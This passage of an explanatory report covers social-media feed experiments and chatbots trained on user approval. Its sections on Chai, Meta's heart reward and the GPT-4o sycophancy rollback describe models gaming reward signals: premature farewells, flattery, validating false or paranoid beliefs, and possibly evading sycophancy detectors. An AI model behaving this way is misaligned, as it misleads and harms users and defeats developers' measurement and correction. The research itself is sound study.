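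People can therefore overuse a platform and still benefit greatly from it, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with an impulsive and a considered side. The brief estimates the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Paying people to cut down raised their reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. The limits had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

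The experiment didn't compare different ways of ranking posts, so it can't show how much of the unwanted use comes from engagement-based ranking. People might also struggle to put down a chronological feed, and web browsers don't rank anything. The participants volunteered for a study of phone use during the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Without this guidance, the limits would probably have had less effect. Short videos have become much more common since 2020, which could have made the problem worse.

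### The case for trusting choices over surveys

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Survey respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, and their answers may predict their behaviour badly. On this view, if a woman asks for fewer angry posts but opens every one she sees, her request reflects who she would like to be, and a feed that followed it would replace her real tastes with more respectable ones.

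But people's choices also conflict with each other, so a company that wants to follow them still has to decide which ones count. Blocking Instagram for tomorrow evening is as much a choice as opening it tonight. Allcott and colleagues' participants gave up money for this kind of restriction, so the evidence that they wanted to use such apps less doesn't depend on a survey. Epstein and colleagues' participants chose both to like posts and to reply to them, and their likes pointed to different values than their replies did.

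The answers in the Twitter study also don't look like an attempt to seem virtuous. People trying to appear tolerant would probably have rejected insults aimed at the other party, but those insults stayed about as common when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted.

Survey answers can also help predict what people do later. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts to rank feeds can make users more likely to keep coming back. The experts were drawing on professional experience rather than a published experiment, but they know about tests that outsiders can't see.

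The sceptics are right that a quick survey answer isn't endorsement. Milli and colleagues' participants rated about twenty tweets in a row and may have grown tired, and they didn't know what reading such tweets for a year would do to them. Still, a click is even weaker evidence of whether somebody would approve on reflection. People's choice of feed is also hard to interpret. In 2023, X users could switch to a chronological feed, and 76% of the participants in the experiment described next used the algorithmic one. That might show approval, but it was also the default.

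### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. The final sample was 4,965 people. Some had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

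| Outcome | Chronological before: stayed | Chronological before: switched the algorithm on | Algorithmic before: stayed | Algorithmic before: switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment (the president of Ukraine) | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
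| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns of figures are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. People who switched the algorithm on also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

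Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02, in the conservative direction. This null result comes from 3,759 people, about three times as many as the result for switching it on. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which is small enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12.

#### The accounts people had come to follow

To find the reason, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and that of posts by political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. It cut the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

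People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they later went back to the chronological feed, those activists' posts would still appear in it. The researchers checked what these participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment and found about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had kept the chronological feed throughout. Only 599 participants supplied feeds at that point, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

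When somebody who has used the algorithm for years switches it off, she loses the ranking but keeps the accounts she found through it. This could explain why her opinions don't change. Another possible explanation is that people had chosen their feed before the experiment, and those who chose the chronological one may react differently to the same posts, perhaps because they care more about controlling what they read. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other background differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

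The experiment had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the opposing one. It also did not change which party they identified with. The researchers suggest that these attitudes are too firmly held to change in a few weeks, while opinions about recent events are easier to influence.

### Why other experiments found something different

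Before this study, the best-known experiments had found no political effects. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced posts from politically like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. They didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

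In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left the algorithm on but changed how often people saw hostile or antidemocratic political posts. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and had at least some politics in their feeds. Over ten days in the summer of 2024, a browser extension sent each feed to a language model before the participant saw it. The model checked posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. A political post counted as hostile or antidemocratic if it expressed at least four.

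After three days without any changes, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for one group, who then saw 91% fewer than a control group. In a separate experiment, it added about 11 a day, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the reader's own politics. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The margins of error are wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first result, but the two experiments gave opposite effects of similar size, as we would expect if the posts were the cause.

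| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of exposure | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | Up to three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | Seven weeks | Some opinions more conservative; no change in affective polarisation |
| X, 2024 | Far fewer hostile posts | One week | Warmer towards the other party |
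| X, 2024 | More hostile posts | One week | Colder towards the other party |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the Meta study only switched the algorithm off, and doing that had no political effect on X either. The study didn't test how Facebook's algorithm affected people when they first used it. The result on X doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm had an effect, because the two companies rank posts differently and X promoted conservative content in 2023.

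A chronological feed also changes many things at once. It showed Facebook users fewer insults but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one type of post, which had made up about a tenth of the average feed, and left most of the rest alone. Their treatment was much more concentrated than switching an algorithm on or off, which may be why they found an effect on affective polarisation after one week, while Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks.

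The timing of the questions matters too. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other side straight after each tweet, while Piccardi and colleagues asked the day after their experiment ended. Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed people within the feed, and those who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale. The later survey showed no significant difference in emotions. Small effects can be real but fade too quickly to affect what someone thinks months later. Nobody has shown how long the 2-degree change lasts.

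All these experiments could miss the effect of ranking on what gets posted, which could be large. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else. If a ranking rewards attacks and parties respond by attacking more, as the Polish party said it had done on Facebook, people in both the treatment and control groups see the harsher posts, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect.

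Piccardi and colleagues also report no significant effect on engagement and suggest that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much of it, but their data don't rule out a large loss. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts instead of 5.0% and reshared 0.46% instead of 0.74%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but if they were real, a company would care a great deal about losing a sixth of its likes and more than a third of its reshares.

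### Would people reject these effects?

An experiment can show that a feed changes people without showing that they would object. Gauthier and colleagues compared the groups' opinions on the war in Ukraine at the end of the experiment but didn't ask participants whether they approved of the feed's influence on those opinions. Some might say they had learned something the newspapers hadn't told them. Participants had also chosen to follow the conservative activists, and kept following them. Others might be annoyed to learn that a company's ranking had influenced their views, particularly if they knew it had pushed news organisations down the feed. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations isn't evidence for either reaction.

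Participants may also be unable to judge an effect they haven't noticed. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X. They could endorse or reject the change only if they knew that the feed had made them colder or warmer towards the other party. Even then, their answer might depend on when they were asked, because someone who has come to dislike the other party may think the dislike is justified.

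The strongest evidence that people would reject what feeds do to them concerns how much time they spend. Most participants who could restrict their own use did so, knowing what they were giving up. The evidence about political posts on Twitter is weaker because it is a small difference in survey answers at one moment. Respondents to the same survey slightly preferred the tweets chosen by engagement-based ranking, so the survey gives no sign that people reject that ranking as a whole.

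Even people who say they are content with their feeds may be mistaken about what is in them. Epstein and colleagues asked participants which values they thought X's algorithm amplified. Both Democrats and Republicans believed the amplified values were closer to their own than they actually were.

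## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' approval?

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' reactions, a habit that earns approval in some conversations can spread to all of them. Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have each reported what happened when they used such reactions.

### Chai: longer conversations and returning users

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to get more of the app's users to come back. Return visits are slow and expensive to measure, so they trained reward models on signals already in the chat logs.

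One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply. Another predicted whether she would keep the reply instead of pressing the button for a different one. A third predicted whether both would happen. The chatbot's parameters stayed fixed, and for each message it sent whichever of four candidate replies the reward model scored highest. Irvine and colleagues tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

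| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most also had the smallest effect on how many people came back. The return figures have error margins of about 4.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more likely explanation is that people also keep typing when a chatbot has misunderstood them, so a label that counts every further message as a success also rewards some replies based on a misunderstanding.

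With more data and other settings, Irvine and colleagues lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Using ten times as many logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5. Explicit ratings were much less useful. About 84% were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

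Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who return to a chatbot have enjoyed using it, and they say that social chatbots should be optimised for engagement and entertainment. Their measures cannot distinguish users who are glad of the company from those who would rather use the app less, like many of the people who set limits on their phones in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

### Meta trains a model to earn hearts

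Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts as a reward signal and tested the results on live users.

They preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were most closely linked to return visits. When a new user gave hearts to a share of the chatbot's first-day replies that was 10 percentage points higher, her odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The calculation adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that hearts, or the replies that earn them, bring anybody back, because cheerful people may simply be quicker both to give hearts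 and to return.

#### A reward model that predicted hearts well

The reward model was a classifier of the kind described earlier, but it predicted hearts instead of thumbs-up, and its input was up to ten turns of a conversation. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples. Because hearts were rare, they raised the share of examples with one from 0.1% to 10%. In 85% of random pairs of replies from later conversations, the model scored the reply with a heart above the one without.

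They also checked whether the reward model could predict the effect of a new chatbot version before release. They had ten past versions of Meta's chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in A/B tests. But nobody had trained those ten versions to score well on the reward model, so the result is little evidence of what happens under heavier optimisation, where the curves that Gao and colleagues measured turn down.

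For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both built from the judgements of paid annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The training was otherwise identical, so differences between the versions can be attributed to this weight. Each version received at least a million prompts from live users.

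| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

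Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain means roughly 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The published margins of error are about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger one. They are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send dozens.

Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful. With the type of loss used to train the helpfulness model, a difference of 0.25 between two answers implies that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. By that rough measure, the fall in helpfulness was moderate at a weight of 0.3 and barely noticeable at 0.1 (about 52%).

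The safety results are less clear. Unsafe answers rose by about the same amount at both weights, and Han and colleagues give no margins of error. Still, one reason to expect some loss of safety was that users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from the training data with a safety filter, but this made little difference, so they kept them and relied on the separate safety reward.

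#### A bubblier tone

The clearest change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. When a user thanked the original model, it might wish her a wonderful rest of the day. A reply with a higher heart score wished her a blessed day of "joy, love, and positivity" and told her to keep smiling.

Hearts rose most in role play, relationship advice and casual companionship, which were also among the areas where people had given hearts before. People who ask how to convert ounces to grams have little reason to send a heart, so their conversations contributed almost nothing to the reward, but they would get the more effusive model too. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

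#### Why the model learned to say goodbye

The version with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic rest of the day and said "Bye!", and kept doing so turn after turn. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

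The training data made this foreseeable. People often gave a heart after the chatbot had helped them, while both sides were saying goodbye, so replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Counting the hearts on replies with and without the word would have shown this before training. In this case of causal Goodhart, the user's satisfaction had led to both the heart and the farewell, but the chatbot could write the farewell whether or not the user was satisfied, and the reward model would still tend to give it a higher score.

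Most of the gain in hearts probably came from changes other than the farewells, such as the warmer tone. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If those extra replies earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%, out of a gain of 28%. The farewells were easy to notice because they were absurd, but a slightly excessive compliment is much harder to recognise as a fault.

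The reward model succeeded at its own task. Its predictions and the number of hearts from real users both rose with each increase in weight, but the connection between a heart and a good answer grew weaker.

The choice of signal matters a great deal. Chai's first label rewarded anything that kept a conversation going, while Meta's hearts rewarded ending it pleasantly. Han and colleagues recommend the lower weight on hearts, and suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. They chose hearts partly because of their link with return visits, but they don't report whether users of the three versions came back more often, and they leave return visits for future work.

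### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case involved far more people and a much less controlled change. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

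#### What went into the update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small adjustments to post-training separately, then combined them in a single model. The training used several reward signals, based on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The relative weight given to each signal helped determine how the model behaved.

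The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

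A few days earlier, soon after the rollback, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

#### The decision to launch

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs safety tests, automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check".

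The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and the company was researching related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that it had to choose between these subjective warnings and the favourable numbers, and that launching because of the positive signals from users was "the wrong call".

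Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the metrics overrule the hands-on checks. The A/B test was also a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to please people in ways they later regret should do well on the same ratings in a test. In OpenAI's account, only the expert testers noticed a problem, and they had no measurement to weigh against the other results.

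#### What the New York Times reported

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric at OpenAI by April 2025, a detail that OpenAI's own account leaves out.

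According to four employees, engineers had made many candidate versions and put a handful into A/B tests. One, which staff came to call "HH", stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said this team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote in its post that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was.

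Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it also tracks whether they return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are reasonable evidence of usefulness for a search engine or a spreadsheet, but weaker evidence for a chatbot that people use as a confidant, since flattery may also bring them back.

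#### The rollback and the promises

Complaints began as soon as the update came out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

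The previous version had the problem too. The Times reports that it was an update from late March, known internally as "GG", and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore restored a model that was less flattering only in comparison with HH. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in general use for only a few days, so these cases can't be used to measure the effect of that one update.

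In its May post, OpenAI promised several changes to the way it approves models:

- It would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was qualitative.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests and A/B metrics.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before launch.
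- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The company had already said in its first post that it would change how it used feedback and weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help if people learn to see through flattery over a few months. But if the company measured long-term satisfaction by return visits, HH would have passed, at least during the A/B test.

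#### How much did the thumbs ratings contribute?

The Times reports that teams at OpenAI attributed the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users liked. In its more cautious published account, OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself but "may have played a part" in combination, and that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

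OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that changes only the ratings signal, as Meta did with hearts, so nobody outside the company can say what share of the flattery came from users' approval. There may not even be a definite share, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that a user presents a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.5 for the flattering one. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9, and developers add this score with a weight of 0.55. The totals are 1.02 for the candid answer and 0.995 for the flattering one, so training still favours candour. Now suppose that the model can use memory to tailor its praise to this user, which raises the rating for the flattering answer to 1.0. Its total becomes 1.05, and training favours flattery. Neither the ratings signal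 nor memory would have caused this alone, so testing each change separately, as OpenAI did with many of its adjustments, would have missed the problem.

The GPT-4o case shows that a large company with several layers of testing could release a model whose fault was obvious to many users within two days. It is weak evidence of how strongly a single training signal affects a model. Meta's experiment is stronger evidence that training on approval changes a model's behaviour, because it varied only the weight on hearts, and the farewells became more common each time that weight was raised.

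### How developers measure sycophancy now

OpenAI used a measure of sycophancy to train its next major model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's training, abilities and safety tests, developers scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the score as a reward signal. They did this because changing the system prompt, as OpenAI had done as an emergency measure in April, has a more limited effect than post-training.

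OpenAI tested its models for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages likely to draw a bad response, with lower scores being better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. GPT-5's reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, scored 0.040. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

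The sample from live use is the more persuasive result, because the prompts came from real people and weren't chosen to provoke flattery. But OpenAI called it preliminary and gave only the relative fall. If 10% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, about 3% still would be after that fall. A sycophancy score used as a reward is also only a proxy, so a model might learn to avoid the phrases the scoring system detects while still telling people what they want to hear. A test using the same scoring system would then show an improvement.

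GPT-5 flattered users less, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some found it cold and said they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but didn't withdraw it from ChatGPT until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at that point.

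#### Users' data in 2026

Developers still learn from users, but their recent system cards describe this only in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists information that users "provide or generate" among the training data, but does not specify what part ratings play in the reward. The GPT-5 card was more specific about the router, the component that chooses a model for each request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, how often they preferred an answer, and whether answers were correct.

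Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) mentions paid crowd workers who choose between answers and help with safety tests. Paid ratings avoid some of the problems with hearts, because crowd workers rate every answer they are shown and aren't doing so at the end of a pleasant chat. They can still prefer an answer that only sounds right.

Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the subjects of its alignment assessment, alongside sabotage and the model's awareness of being tested. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note on a personal website, relays Anthropic's claim that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on an evaluation called Petri. That is close to the fall OpenAI reported for GPT-5, but the companies used different tests and starting points, so the figures can't show which company's models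 flatter less.

#### Replaying real conversations before a launch

OpenAI has also begun to use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave, and piloted the method with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Developers take recent conversations with names and other identifying details removed, delete the last answer, and have the new model write its own. An automated system then labels the new answers, and the developers count how often each kind of problem occurs.

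OpenAI published forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 would produce disallowed content, using conversations with GPT-5.5 from people who had allowed it to use their data. It expected harassment, for example, in about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers. It also forecast that disallowed answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last answers and compared the results with the originals. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

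The same procedure could count flattering answers, and unlike an A/B test it doesn't depend on whether users enjoy them. But the new model writes only the last answer, and the earlier messages come from the user's conversation with the old model. If a model and a user encourage each other over fifty messages, the replay will miss most of that process. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

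Some newer tests cover attachment as well as flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users under 18, OpenAI tests emotional reliance separately, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI built these tests from especially hard cases, so the scores don't show how often a teenager in ordinary use would get a response that encourages emotional reliance.

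## Do people approve of answers that leave them worse off?

Developers who train a chatbot on ratings assume that people mostly approve of answers that are good for them. The flattering GPT-4o update cast doubt on this, but OpenAI has published nothing on whether the users who liked that model were worse off. Other researchers have studied approval and harm together, in the logs of a real chatbot and in experiments.

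### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic. The team wanted to know how often a conversation could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. It is seldom possible to tell a user's values from a transcript, so the team mainly rated the potential for such distortion, from none to severe.

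A chatbot can distort a user's beliefs by confirming or inventing something false or unfounded. In some severe cases, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude told them they had found a "SMOKING GUN". Claude agreed with users' existing beliefs more often than it made things up, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling.

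A conversation could distort a user's judgement if she leaves moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether her partner is "toxic". It could distort her actions if she hands over decisions or messages that express her values. Some users asked for the exact wording and timing of romantic messages, apparently sent the messages unchanged, and came back to ask for more.

One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a larger one rated the rest. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

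These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale an error of one level can turn "mild" into "moderate", and Sharma and colleagues' main cutoff lies between those two levels. Severe cases are also so rare that even a low error rate matters. If the procedure wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%.

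### Which conversations users liked

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used the share of thumbs-up across the whole sample as a baseline and compared it with the share among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. The table combines the results from the two samples.

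| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential, all conversations | 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Signs that it happened, all conversations | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
| Approval with moderate or severe potential | Above baseline | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Approval where it seems to have happened | Above baseline | Well below baseline | Well below baseline |

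The higher approval for conversations with potential may partly reflect how they were classified. The classification guidelines lower a conversation's rating for potential if the user pushes back against what the chatbot tells her. The conversations with high potential are therefore partly selected for users who accepted its answers, and such users are probably more likely to press thumbs-up. Subject matter doesn't fully explain the higher approval. People may be kinder about personal advice than about broken code, but the pattern was the same across subject areas.

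People also choose whether to rate, and the mix of people who rate can change. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, though it stayed below 10%. One explanation Sharma and colleagues consider is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people press thumbs-down over a failed task and personal conversations make up more of the ratings. If so, developers who rely on ratings will increasingly learn from conversations in which it is hard to tell whether the user benefited.

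### Harms that people notice and harms they don't

The last row of the table suggests that approval falls once people notice the harm. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, damaged a relationship, and returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These users knew what had gone wrong, but a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy against her may be grateful to the chatbot for explaining it. Most users in the belief cases still held the belief and expressed no regret.

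However, part of this contrast follows from how Sharma and colleagues defined the cases. They counted a distorted judgement or action as having happened only if the user expressed regret, discomfort or something similar, so low approval in those cases is hardly surprising. They didn't require regret for a distorted belief. If a user thanked Claude for opening her eyes to something false, her thanks could be the evidence that she believed it. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether people are generally better at noticing distorted actions than distorted beliefs. The cases do include real people who came away with false beliefs and approved of the conversation.

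Regret can also come too late to affect the rating. Suppose a user asks for a message ending a friendship, likes the draft and presses thumbs-up. She sends it, and a week later she wishes she hadn't. Unless she changes her rating, the training data still records the draft as a success. Sharma and colleagues could find regret only where users expressed it in the same conversation, so their count is probably too low.

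*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) helps to explain why a false belief can feel well supported. It describes a chatbot that picks examples to fit what the user already thinks, while the user takes them for a fair sample. For example, she might be trying to guess the rule behind some sequences of numbers. She suspects "even numbers that go up by two", but the true rule is "any rising numbers", and she considers the two equally likely. If only one in ten of the sequences allowed by the true rule also fits hers, a randomly drawn example such as 4, 6, 8 is ten times as likely under her rule. The chatbot shows her three such examples, all genuine, and her only mistake is to assume that they were drawn at random. Correct reasoning from that assumption gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule.

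In an experiment with a number task, participants who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became slightly more confident between the first and third rounds, by an average of 5.4 points (standard deviation 22.7). *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also cites research by Noshin and colleagues in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy. These users resemble the simulated airline customers in Kongsilp's experiment, who sincerely thanked an agent for changes it had not made.

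### What a preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting a disempowering answer, for example by asking the chatbot to confirm a claim or decide what the user should do. They kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose the best of n answers, for n up to 32. Another model judged whether the chosen answer supported disempowerment.

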